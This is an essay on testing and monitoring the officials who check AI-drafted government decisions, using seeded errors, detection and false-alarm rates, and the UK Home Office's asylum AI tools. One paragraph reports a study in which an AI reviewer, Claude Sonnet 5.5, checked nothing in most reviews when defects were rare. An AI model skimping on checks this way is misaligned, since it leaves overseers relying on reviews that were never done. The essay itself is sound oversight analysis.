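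A US federal agency may need some of this evidence anyway. Ascher and Lewis point out that courts already expect agencies to explain and defend the mathematical models behind their rules. They infer that an agency using a language model to write rules must explain how it validated the output and why it considers the results reliable.

Delay is a stronger objection to some trials than to others. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, published in 2026, reports a trial of software for placing refugees in Switzerland. The trial assigned cases at random from January 2020 to June 2023 and had to follow them for three years to learn who found work. In a seeded-error trial, experts decide the right answer before the referee opens the file, so the agency could have results within weeks.

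The third objection is that officials also make mistakes without AI, so an agency that declines to use an AI tool may be protecting a bad process. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment, which a creditor can win when the debtor does not respond to the lawsuit. Four percent had defects that should have prevented any judgment, and 10 percent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount. The court's attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements.

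Worledge and colleagues then gave 66 law students real case files to review, with or without an AI assistant that quoted the relevant passages. With the assistant, students were 6.0 percent more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9 percent faster. The students were not court staff, and they had more time than the staff do. The study also used only the errors already in the files, which makes rare kinds hard to study. It is still a close precedent for the trial described below, because it used real files and compared aided with unaided review.

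Trials with working officials are also possible. Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) ran a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 in which child protection workers had support from an algorithm when deciding which cases to investigate.

Green would admit a tool only if it improves officials' decisions, so his proposal already allows for a comparison with unaided officials. His default of leaving the work to people is harder to defend where their record is poor. Worledge and colleagues estimate that there may be more than a thousand erroneous debt judgments a year in Los Angeles. If a tool could prevent half of them, delaying its use for six months to test it would allow about 250 avoidable errors. But if the tool made decisions worse, using it during those six months would add errors, and without a test the court wouldn't know whether it was helping or hurting.

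### Setting the pass mark first

An agency should decide what counts as passing the test before anyone sees a result. Langer and colleagues warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always defend its choice afterwards.

The pass mark can be based on how many wrong reasons the agency is prepared to issue. Suppose the tool gets 900 of 10,000 drafts wrong, and officials working alone would get 400 of the same cases wrong. To do no worse than officials alone, reviewers must catch at least 500 of the tool's 900 errors, or 56 percent. To halve the officials' errors, they must catch 700, or 78 percent. The agency should set the mark before the test, because a manager who already knew that reviewers had caught 70 percent would be tempted to choose the lower standard.

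For the invented trial, the agency publishes these marks:

- The lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate must be above 56 percent.
- The upper end of the interval for the false alarm rate on sound drafts must be below 20 percent.
- Reviewers must catch at least nine of the 15 seeded errors of each kind.

Using the ends of the intervals guards against passing by luck. The third mark is less precise because it rests on only 15 errors, but it prevents a very good result on citations from offsetting a very bad one on omissions. For asylum decisions, where a mistake can lead to someone's death, the agency should require far better results than existing practice achieves.

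Professionals may not pass a test that requires a detection rate of 56 percent, even if that rate sounds low. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients found only a quarter to a third of the planted errors. That result doesn't predict how referees will do, because the task was different and messages to patients are shorter than rulings.

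### Drafts, files and planted errors

The agency picks 20 referees at random, including new ones, because volunteers would probably be the people most interested in AI or most confident in their own checking. It assigns ten to work with the tool and ten without it. Each referee using the tool reviews 20 drafts in the real software, under the daily target the agency plans to impose. The other ten decide the same 200 files in the usual way.

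All the files come from closed appeals, so no claimant can lose benefits because of a planted mistake. But the agency can't assume the old outcome was correct, as the Los Angeles audit shows. Worledge and colleagues had three trained law students judge each requirement separately and took the majority view. The students had detailed guidelines, but on two of the seven requirements they agreed only moderately after allowing for chance. An agency should expect its experts to disagree more about whether a claimant had good cause to quit. It can leave out the files they disagree on, but then the trial covers only cases with a clear answer.

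Of the 200 drafts, 140 are sound and 60 contain one seeded error each, with 15 errors of each kind. In the appeal of the worker whose week fell from 38 hours to 22, the four kinds might look like this:

| Kind of error | What the draft contains | How the referee could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | The employer cut the week to 32 hours | Read the work schedule |
| Wrong authority | A precedent about shift times, cited for a cut in hours | Open the precedent |
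| Omission | No mention of the worker's email | Search the file and read her testimony |
| Bad weighing | The email asks for her old hours back, but the draft calls it too vague to count | Compare the email with the rule |

Each error must affect the reasoning, since spotting a wrong job title takes only proofreading. Some errors should leave the outcome correct, because a test that counts only outcomes, like the one in Nevada's contract, would miss them. When the error is one of weighing, the experts must agree beforehand that the draft's view is untenable, or referees will lose marks for reasonable disagreement.

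Finding an omission means redoing the tool's work, as Williams argues, so the referees need the whole file and a realistic amount of time. But omissions may not be the hardest errors to catch. The doctors in the study of patient messages found omissions about as often as objective errors, so the agency should count each kind separately.

Airport security has the most developed precedent. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Many countries require the system. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass an image test before they return to screening. The average detection rate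 at the European airport in the study was 88 percent.

A screener could score well by learning to spot the fakes, because some of the false threats were poor imitations. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images, and 34 percent had visible flaws or showed implausible scenes, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The proportion was 65 percent for images of loose items in trays but only 8 percent for images of bags.

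A referee could do the same if a planted sentence had a different tone or date format from the rest of the draft. The best seeded errors are therefore mistakes the tool has actually made. Nevada's DETR, for example, could have reused the faulty drafts from its tests on old appeals. If the agency has too few, it can have the tool write a new draft from a file with one document removed, then give the referee that draft with the complete file.

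### Restating, repairing and defending the reasons

A referee may reject a wrong draft for a bad reason, or without being able to correct it. An examiner therefore picks three drafts for closer work after the referee has finished all 20. The three include a sound draft and, if there is one, a wrong draft that the referee accepted. Starting the closer work earlier would alert her to the kinds of error in the trial.

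For the restatement, the referee puts the draft away and explains in her own words what it decides, which rule it applies, and which finding the result depends on. In the unemployment appeal, she passes if she identifies the finding that the worker never raised the cut, and fails if she recites all seven lines of the draft without singling that finding out.

For the repair, the referee has to use the normal software to write a ruling she would be willing to issue. If she strikes "never raised it" and awards benefits but makes no finding on whether the cut was large, she has caught the error, but the employer could still get her decision overturned. The examiner also records how long the repair took, because the agency will need to know this when it sets targets.

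The oral defence takes about ten minutes. A lawyer plays the worker and raises an objection that the draft does not address, such as "I wrote to my manager about my 22 hours. Why doesn't that count?" The referee may consult the file but not the AI system. She passes if she answers from the evidence and the rule, or if she concedes the point and reopens the finding. She fails if she only repeats the draft, however fluently. Samaha warns that live explanations are expensive, but limiting them to three per referee keeps the cost down.

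The scorers should not know who reviewed a draft or which group the person was in. They read a transcript of the defence, so that a confident voice doesn't raise the score. Hiding the groups requires putting all the final rulings into the same format, though a scorer may still recognise the model's style. Two people should score each item, since a large disagreement between them would mean the marking guide is too vague.

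### Reading the results of 200 drafts

Suppose the ten referees in the AI group produce these results:

| Drafts | Number | Rejected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a false fact | 15 | 13 | 87% |
| With a wrong authority | 15 | 14 | 93% |
| With an omission | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| With bad weighing | 15 | 9 | 60% |
| All wrong drafts | 60 | 42 | 70% |
| Sound drafts | 140 | 14 | 10% |

The detection rate is 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 57 to 80 percent. The false alarm rate is 10 percent, with an interval from about 6 to 16 percent. Both rates meet the published marks, though the detection rate barely does. The referees fail on omissions because they caught six of 15 and needed nine.

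Neither the overall detection rate nor the overall false-alarm rate means much alone, because a referee could catch every wrong draft by rejecting all drafts, or avoid false alarms by accepting them all. A referee who rejected 70 percent of the wrong drafts and 70 percent of the sound ones would do no better than one who rejected 70 percent of drafts at random.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which a person has to pick out signs of trouble from everything else. Researchers in that field combine the two rates into a sensitivity index, written d′. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, apply it to people who check automated work:

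d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. Half the curve lies below 0, 70 percent lies below 0.52, and 10 percent lies below −1.28. The referees therefore score 0.52 − (−1.28), or about 1.8. A score of zero would mean they couldn't tell wrong drafts from sound ones.

The index d′ helps separate skill from strictness. Referees in a second office might catch 85 percent of wrong drafts and reject 22 percent of sound ones, which also gives a d′ of about 1.8. They would be about as good as the first office's referees at telling wrong drafts from sound ones, but more willing to reject drafts. The first office could probably catch more errors by rejecting more drafts too. Whether it should depends on how much harm a wrong reason does compared with an unnecessary rejection, which d′ doesn't measure.

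Sampling error alone means the first office's score could lie between about 1.4 and 2.2, by the standard approximation that Gan and Gan use. They note that when false alarms are rare, most of this uncertainty comes from the sound drafts, so an agency can get a more precise score by including many sound drafts. The formula also assumes that sound and wrong drafts vary equally in how suspicious they look. If wrong drafts vary more, because some errors are obvious and others almost invisible, researchers need a different index.

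If the agency plans to give referees an AI critic as well, it should test them with and without the critic. Gan and Gan would also score the critic alone on the same drafts, which helps show whether people make full use of what it finds.

### From the trial to 10,000 decisions

The agency can now estimate a year's errors and delays. If 900 of 10,000 drafts are wrong and referees miss 30 percent of those, the agency will send out about 270 wrong reasons. The interval for the detection rate gives a range of roughly 180 to 380 wrong reasons. Referees will also reopen about 910 of the 9,100 sound drafts. Reopening them will take 910 hours at an hour each and delay decisions for people whose drafts were right.

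In real work, the referees would reject more sound drafts (910) than wrong ones (630). In the trial, three-quarters of the rejected drafts were wrong because the agency had planted so many errors. A manager who didn't expect this change might conclude that the referees had become fussy and press them to accept more drafts.

The stricter office would issue only 135 wrong reasons a year but reopen about 2,000 sound drafts. It would prevent 135 more wrong reasons than the other office but reopen nearly 1,100 more sound drafts, or about eight for each additional wrong reason prevented. That trade-off may be worthwhile for asylum claims but not for festival grants.

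These estimates assume that the referees repair every draft they rightly reject and introduce no errors into the sound ones they reopen. If they get a tenth of the 630 repairs wrong and turn a tenth of the 910 sound drafts into wrong decisions, they add about 150 errors, for a total of more than 420. The agency can replace these guesses with the results of the repair test. The 9 percent error rate is also uncertain. If the agency found 45 wrong drafts in a random sample of 500 past files, the tool's true error rate could be from about 7 to 12 percent.

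The share of errors that referees catch also depends on the mix of errors. If two-thirds of the tool's real mistakes were omissions and the rest were split equally among the other three kinds, the same referees would catch only 53 percent, and about 420 wrong reasons would go out, not counting any bungled repairs. The agency should therefore find out how often its tool makes each kind of mistake and weight the test results to match.

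The comparison with the unaided group needs care for the same reason. In the trial, 30 percent of the drafts were wrong, against 9 percent in real use. Suppose the ten referees without AI decide ten of the 200 files wrongly, while the AI group lets through 18 wrong drafts. The AI group has nearly twice as many errors in the trial, but at the real rate it would let through about 270 in 10,000 cases, not counting errors from bad repairs, and the unaided group would make about 500. It is also useful to sort the unaided group's errors by kind, since people working alone have their own blind spots. *Man and machine* (2026) describes research in which judges tended to release high-risk defendants whose current charge was minor, and to treat low-risk defendants as dangerous when the charge was serious.

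An agency that issues thousands of drafts can take a random sample of them and measure what its referees do across many drafts. Williams doubts that statistics can support conclusions about generated documents, because each is a particular piece of writing and a judgment about one does not carry over to the next. The objection holds for any single ruling, since the worker can't learn from a 70 percent detection rate whether her referee caught the mistake in her own case.

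### How many errors it takes to claim a low miss rate

An agency may want to claim that its officials miss fewer than 5 percent of wrong drafts. If they actually miss 5 percent, the chance that they catch all of n independent seeded errors is 0.95^n, which is 5.1 percent for 58 errors and 4.8 percent for 59. So if officials catch all 59 errors in a test, the agency can claim with 95 percent confidence that their miss rate is below 5 percent. If they miss one, the agency needs a test with 93 seeded errors to make the same claim.

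Catching all 60 seeded errors in the invented trial would have been just enough to rule out miss rates above about 5 percent. The trial has only 15 omissions, and catching all of them would rule out only miss rates above about 18 percent. An agency whose officials find every error in a workshop with five examples has shown very little about how often they miss errors.

The 59 errors also have to be independent. If ten referees review the same six drafts, the agency has 60 answers but only six different errors, and all six may be unusually easy to catch.

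### Why officials may do worse at work than in the trial

The trial uses only ten referees, and the interval of 57 to 80 percent treats their answers as unrelated. In fact a careful referee will tend to catch most of her six errors and a careless one will miss several. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of errors by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of errors each person reviews and ρ is the correlation between the answers of one person. With six errors each and a modest correlation of 0.1, the 60 errors carry as much information as 40 independent ones. The interval widens to about 55 to 82 percent, and the agency no longer meets its first mark. If only three referees had reviewed all 60 errors, the interval would run from about 48 to 85. It is better to have many officials review a few drafts each than the reverse.

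Officials also know they are being tested, so they will probably check more carefully than usual. The agency can't fairly hide the trial from them, but it can withhold how many drafts are wrong and spread the test drafts over several weeks among their normal cases. Similarly, airport screeners know that they will see fake threats but not when.

The hardest limit to remove is that errors are much more common in the trial than in real work. Psychologists have found that people miss things more often when those things are rare, and that this is true even of trained radiologists and airport screeners. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among distorted Ls. One in ten ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays that all contained a T, and gave feedback on those, students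 also found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with hardly any false alarms.

Reading a ruling differs from looking for a letter, so the size of the effect may not carry over. If the direction does, a trial in which 30 percent of drafts are wrong will overstate how well the referees find errors. In a second experiment by Becker and colleagues, which used two target letters, students improved most on the letter that the researchers had planted more often. An agency that plants mainly invented citations might therefore make its officials better at finding those but no better at finding a missing email.

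AI reviewers can show a similar pattern. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed AI-written drafts, some with wrong figures, and could look up the original accounts. When only 2 percent of the drafts were defective, it checked nothing in three-quarters of its reviews. The experiment is not evidence about people, as the paper notes, but it matters to an agency that relies on an AI critic to make up for officials' fatigue.

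The agency could run part of the trial at the real error rate. At 9 percent, it would need about 670 drafts to include 60 errors, and checking them at 28 minutes each would take more than 310 hours. A large agency can spare the staff time, but a smaller one can instead treat its 70 percent as the best its referees are likely to achieve, and set the pass mark well above the rate it needs in practice.

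### After a failed trial

The invented agency has failed the test on omissions and, once the results are corrected for having only ten referees, on overall detection. It can narrow its use of the tool, give officials more time or expertise, or not deploy it.

Narrowing the tool's use makes sense when the results are this uneven. The referees caught 27 of the 30 false facts and wrong authorities, so the agency might keep using the drafts in appeals that depend on a filing date, where there is little to omit. In good-cause appeals, it could use the tool only to list relevant passages and have the referee write the ruling. Listing passages is a new use and needs its own trial.

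More time will help if referees ran out of it. The agency can check by comparing the omissions they caught with those they missed. If they read the whole transcript when they caught an omission but only part of it when they missed one, it is reasonable to try raising the allowance from 28 minutes to 45. Across 10,000 drafts, this would add about 2,800 hours a year, far less than the expected saving. If they read everything and didn't see why the email mattered, they need training in the law or a colleague who knows it.

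Either change calls for a new trial with new errors, since referees will remember the old ones. The agency should publish every attempt, because repeated attempts raise the chance of passing by luck. A group whose true detection rate is exactly at the pass mark has about a 2.5 percent chance of passing a single trial, but about a 12 percent chance of passing at least one of five.

The agency might also ask the vendor for a better tool. Green argues that an agency should fix or stop using a tool that needs frequent correction. If the vendor cut the error rate from 9 percent to 3 percent, referees with the same detection rate would let through 90 wrong reasons a year instead of 270. Their detection rate might not stay the same once errors became rarer, so the agency would need to test this change too.

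If none of this works, the agency should leave the decisions to officials without the tool. Green points out that the agency can still make other changes. The unaided group's results will show where officials go wrong by themselves, and the agency can spend the money meant for the tool on more referees or better templates. This will be easier if it has not already paid for the tool. A contract could also let the agency withdraw without penalty if its own officials fail the trial.

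## Checking that capacity lasts once the tool is in use

A trial shows what one group of officials could do with one version of a tool at one pace of work. After launch, officials who rarely work without the tool get less practice, managers may raise targets, experienced people leave, and the vendor updates the model.

Turnover alone can quickly make a trial out of date. Tuckett (2026) reports in *An inspection of asylum casework* that 882 asylum decision-makers at the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, left between April 2024 and May 2025, typically after about 11 months in the role. This was an annual rate of 42.2 percent. If 20 referees passed a trial and then left at that rate, about 12 would remain after one year and seven after two.

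The Home Office also raised its productivity targets in July 2025, when none of its main asylum units was meeting its quality target. A referee who passed a trial when she had 28 minutes for each draft hasn't shown that she can find the same errors in 20 minutes.

### Evidence of lost skill from other professions

The best-known study of skill loss is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which covers four Polish clinics that introduced software to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. It compares only examinations done without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. The 95 percent confidence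 interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The doctors were all experienced, and they still did many examinations without AI in the later period. So an agency can't assume that a few unaided cases a month will keep its officials in practice. But the study was observational, so busier clinics or different patients could explain part of the fall.

New staff may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, and gave an AI assistant to a randomly chosen half. The assisted group was not significantly faster, and on a quiz afterwards, without AI, it scored 50 percent while the others scored 67 percent. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score better than those who had it write the code.

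This result matters most in offices with high turnover and little training. In Tuckett's survey of asylum decision-makers, 44 percent said they had received no mentoring. A caseworker who starts the job with AI summaries may get little practice at finding the important passages in a long transcript.

Neither study involved officials or written rulings, and spotting a growth on a moving image is a different skill from noticing that a draft ignores an email. The studies give an agency good reason to keep measuring its officials' skills, but no basis for predicting how much skill those officials will lose.

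### What the Home Office tested

The Home Office uses two AI tools in asylum casework. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses an applicant's interview transcript, which can exceed 50 pages. Asylum Policy Search answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in an applicant's country by finding and summarising the department's policy notes.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots held between May and December 2024. The summary tool's pilot ran in two decision-making units chosen because they were available. In its first phase, 60 caseworkers used the tool and 15 worked without it. Those who used it reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32 percent) faster, which implies that the others took about 72 minutes. In a separate pilot, the policy search tool saved an average of 37 minutes per case.

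Before caseworkers saw any summaries, technical specialists read them all and removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or incomplete. Among users of the remaining summaries, 23 percent, or about six of the 26 survey respondents, said they were not fully confident in the information. Only 42 percent thought the summary gave them the right amount of information. The designers left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot simple, and some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result.

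The Home Office also checked a sample of decisions and found similar quality with and without the tool, but the evaluation does not give the sample size. Researchers interviewed 11 users to find out about overreliance, and none felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions.

The pilot measured time, opinions and the quality of some finished decisions. It did not test whether caseworkers could find errors, because the specialists had already removed the summaries they knew to be wrong, so the finding on decision quality applies only to screened summaries. Interviews can't show whether caseworkers find errors either, since a caseworker who relied on a wrong summary without noticing would sincerely say that it hadn't misled her.

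The Home Office already had the material for a better test. Assuming one summary per case, the specialists removed about 30 summaries in addition to those for the 334 cases logged by the tool's users. The department could have given caseworkers closed cases seeded with these real mistakes and counted how many they caught.

### From pilot to every caseworker

The policy search tool reached all asylum decision-makers in July 2025. In April 2026, a member of parliament asked about error rates, and the minister Alex Norris cited the pilot's 9 percent figure in a written answer on 20 April (*Asylum*, 2026). On 28 April, Norris told Parliament that the summary tool had become operational the day before and that the department was still setting out how it would evaluate the tool in use. The Home Office's evaluation had recommended continuous monitoring from the early stages of any roll-out.

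Most of the public information about the tool since then comes from *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published on 12 October 2026 by Open Rights Group, a campaign group that wants to ban AI in immigration decisions. The report draws on ministers' answers and letters and on replies to freedom of information requests. According to the report, Home Office specialists checked 0.3 percent of the summaries generated between April and July.

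The checks covered 203 summaries, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. At the first review, 22 percent failed. Specialists then examined 56 summaries at a second review, and 30 of those failed, or 15 percent of the 203. Open Rights Group acknowledges that the exact procedure for failing a summary is unclear.

According to a freedom of information reply quoted in a personal newsletter, *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), a summary fails if specialists judge it not useful for getting oriented in the case, or if it scores two or below for factual consistency. Specialists also score whether it left out the most important facts, but that score alone cannot make it fail. A specialist might still judge a summary not useful because of an omission, but one that accurately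 describes an applicant's journey and leaves out her arrest could pass. The true rate of serious omissions may therefore be higher than the failure rate suggests.

Open Rights Group's further claim that the summaries receive no quality assurance is too strong, because specialists checked 203 of them. Its concern about the policy search tool is better founded. Norris said in April that specialists were still testing it, but by August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped. Conditions in applicants' countries change, so an old test may be a poor guide to how well the tool summarises new policy notes.

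The group also questions whether the tools save time. It found that the average number of decisions per month since April was about 42 percent lower than in the same period of 2025. Staffing and many other things affect that number, so the fall is not evidence that the summaries slowed caseworkers down. It does show that saving 23 minutes in a pilot does not necessarily lead to more decisions.

### The Home Office's position

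A Home Office spokesperson said that trained caseworkers decide every asylum claim and that the AI tools, which "cannot be used in isolation", only help them navigate interview records and policy information. The department says it regularly monitors the tools' performance and has committed to publishing updated evaluations. These statements come from WIRED's reporting, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The borders inspectorate has asked Open Rights Group for more information as it chooses next year's topics, but will not confirm whether it is considering inspecting the tools.

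Norris also answered that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding, and that routine quality checks cover whether they considered every document. If caseworkers follow the rule, a bad summary should do little harm. Illingworth replies that the measured saving was in the time spent reviewing transcripts, so the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the record. That doesn't quite follow, because someone who knows the outline of a story can read it faster without skipping anything. The pilot recorded how long caseworkers took but not what they read, so it can't show whether they skipped parts of the record.

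The Home Office could learn more from the checks it has already made. About 45 summaries of real claims failed the first review. A specialist could read the decisions in those claims to see whether the caseworker had corrected the mistake or repeated it. This would begin to measure the caseworkers' performance as well as the tool's.

### What a small sample can show

Suppose an agency generates 10,000 summaries and checks 0.3 percent of them, or 30. If three are faulty, the estimated error rate is 10 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3.5 to 26 percent. The agency may have issued anywhere from about 350 to 2,600 faulty summaries. If the error rate in the pilot was 9 percent, the agency couldn't tell whether the tool was now doing better or making errors nearly three times as often.

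If it checked 300 summaries and found 30 faulty ones, the estimate would still be 10 percent, but the interval would narrow to between 7 and 14 percent. At 72 minutes per transcript, those checks would take 360 hours. Saving 23 minutes on each of 10,000 cases frees more than 3,800 hours, so the larger sample would use less than a tenth of the time saved.

The width of the interval depends almost entirely on the number of checks, rather than the percentage of summaries checked, so the Home Office's 203 checks would give nearly the same precision for 7,000 summaries as for 70,000. If the specialists chose them at random, the interval is about 11 to 20 percent for the 15 percent failure rate and about 17 to 28 percent for the 22 percent rate. Both intervals are above the pilot's 9 percent, though the specialists in the pilot may have applied a different standard.

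The 0.3 percent is also a rough estimate. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it generated, so Open Rights Group assumed about 70,000, based on the department's average monthly caseload. But the tool became operational only on 27 April, so three months of cases, or about 53,000, may be closer. That would make the share about 0.4 percent.

The reported failure rates are therefore more worrying than the small share checked. Still, 203 checks spread evenly over 20 nationalities would give only about ten each, so the agency could easily miss that the tool did badly on interviews with applicants from one country. The checks also don't help applicants whose summaries nobody sampled.

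Asking staff to report problems takes fewer resources than sampling but can't replace it. Illingworth found that the Home Office's inbox for reporting errors had received seven reports in four months. Caseworkers may have noticed few errors, or noticed many and been too busy to report them.

### Checks to keep running

An agency that has passed a trial can watch for later decline in four ways.

| Check | What the agency does | What it reveals | What it misses |
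|---|---|---|---|
| Random re-decision | A second official decides a random sample of files without AI and without seeing the first decision | Wrong decisions in either direction | Mistakes that both officials make |
| Seeded errors | It puts a few drafts with known mistakes into the normal queue | Whether officials still find errors | How often the tool makes real errors |
| Review of overrides and agreements | Someone compares random samples of changed and unchanged drafts with the full file | Errors that officials let through, and sound drafts that they spoiled | Mistakes the reviewer repeats because she has seen the draft |
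| Appeal outcomes | It sends each result, with the tribunal's reasons, to the official and her team | Errors that claimants noticed and could prove | Mistaken awards, and people who never appeal |

Careful officials sometimes disagree even without AI, so re-decision needs a baseline. If two referees working separately disagreed on 8 percent of files before launch and on 15 percent a year later, the agency should look for the cause. At two hours a file, 200 re-decisions would take 400 hours, but they would give officials regular practice at deciding without the tool. The Polish study suggests this may not be enough to preserve their skill.

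As in the trial, the seeded errors should come from closed files. The software should block the ruling from going out and notify the referee of the planted error soon after she signs or rejects the draft. Suppose referees caught 70 percent of seeded errors in the trial and the agency now plants 15 every three months. If they catch eight, the interval for their catch rate runs from about 30 to 75 percent, which includes 70, so nothing may have changed. If they catch 30 of 60 over the year, the interval runs from about 38 to 62 percent, which is entirely below 70, so the decline is probably real. Each of ten referees would see only six errors a year, too few to judge any one of them.

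Appeal results are the easiest evidence to get, because the tribunal has already done the work, but they are useful only if they reach the people who made the decisions. Tuckett found that the Home Office had been unable to send appeal outcomes to its asylum units since it changed its casework software. A small team did review some refusals before they reached a tribunal. Of the refusals it withdrew in 2024, 74 percent were incorrect or partly flawed. The inspector recommended feeding such findings back to decision-makers, and the Home Office accepted all three of his recommendations, the Electronic Immigration Network reports.

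Some routine checks predate the summary tool, so they could show whether decisions changed after April 2026. The Home Office aims to sample 2 percent of asylum decisions, down from 3.5 percent. For the year to October 2025, inspectors calculated that 54 percent of sampled decisions were satisfactory, while the Home Office calculated 62 percent. The Home Office would need to resolve that difference first, or a change in counting could be mistaken for an effect of the tool.

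### What a low override rate means

The override rate is hard to interpret, though managers may prefer to watch it because software can calculate it without anyone opening a file. Two hypothetical offices with 1,000 drafts each illustrate the difficulty.

| | Good tool, careful officials | Poor tool, rubber-stamping |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong drafts overridden | 14 | 20 |
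| Sound drafts overridden | 10 | 4 |
| Override rate | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Wrong drafts signed | 6 | 180 |

Reviewing the overrides wouldn't reveal the problem. In the second office, 20 of the 24 overrides were justified, compared with 14 of 24 in the first. The difference is in the 976 drafts that each office signed unchanged. If a reviewer checked 100 of these from each office against their files, she would expect to find about one wrong draft in the first office and 18 in the second. She should decide each case before reading the draft.

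A third office might have the good tool but officials who sign everything. It would send out 20 wrong drafts in 1,000, so a sample of 100 would probably contain about two. The office would look nearly as good as the first on that evidence, but its officials would catch nothing if the tool got worse. Seeded errors would reveal this at once. An agency therefore needs to seed errors as well as review agreements, because the review can show whether its decisions are wrong now but not whether officials would notice errors.

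The override rate can still prompt an investigation. If it falls from 6 percent to 2 percent in the month after managers raise the daily target, the new target is a more likely cause than a sudden improvement in the tool. A rise after a software update may mean that the new version makes more mistakes, or only that its mistakes are easier to see.

### When a new model needs a new trial

Alongside the dossier and deference to audit, Caputo proposes a "material-model-change trigger". It would specify when an update to an AI system amounts to amending the rule the system applies and therefore requires the agency to go through a new legal process. Suppose one version of a drafting tool treats a 20 percent cut in hours as large, and the next version requires 30 percent. No legislator or official has changed the law, but the tool now drafts denials of benefits for workers whose hours fell by 25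 percent. If referees mostly sign the drafts, the update has changed the rule in practice.

The difficulty is deciding which updates count as material. An agency that decides this itself has a reason to call every update minor, but requiring public consultation for each one would discourage it from installing fixes. A threshold set in advance would help. The agency could run the old and new versions on the same 500 closed files and count how many outcomes differ. It should also run the old version twice as a control. If the two runs of the old version differ on ten files, and the old and new versions differ on 40, the update has probably changed more than the wording.

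Caputo's trigger concerns the rule that the system applies. Officials may need a new trial even when the rule stays the same, because an update can change how easy the tool's errors are to find. In the invented trial, referees caught 40 percent of omissions and an average of 80 percent of the other errors. The old tool got 900 of 10,000 drafts wrong, with equal numbers of each kind of error, and referees let 270 through. Suppose a new version gets 700 of 10,000 drafts wrong, but 600 of those errors are omissions. The referees would catch 240 omissions and 80 other errors and let 380 through, so the agency would issue more wrong reasons even though the tool had become more accurate.

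After any change to the model, its instructions or the documents it can search, the agency should therefore compare the old and new versions on the kinds of error they make as well as on outcomes. If the new version makes the same kinds of error about as often, a few extra seeded errors over the following months should be enough. If it makes more of the errors that officials often miss, the agency should run a new trial with officials before switching. Purely cosmetic changes, such as a corrected letterhead, need neither extra seeded errors nor a new trial.

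Each new use needs its own trial. In December 2025 Norris told Parliament that the Home Office was working on further tools, including an assistant for writing asylum letters. If that assistant drafts the reasons for refusing a claim, caseworkers will have to test an argument for an outcome, which neither pilot required.

None of this is possible unless the agency knows when the model changes. Its contract should require notice of updates and let it keep the old version while it tests the new one. Outsiders also need to know. Open Rights Group states that the Home Office tools run on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Bot Mutiny's account of the WIRED report names GPT-4, and Illingworth notes that no published government document names the model. So an applicant's lawyer would be unable to find out whether the pilot had tested the version that summarised her client's interview.

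Staff can also switch models without telling anyone. In Tuckett's survey, 15 percent of decision-makers said they had used AI tools other than the two approved ones. Inspectors also found that some had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters, and managers said they had dealt with those cases. A trial of the approved tool doesn't show how well officials check text from other tools, so the agency should also ask in its regular reviews which tools each official used.
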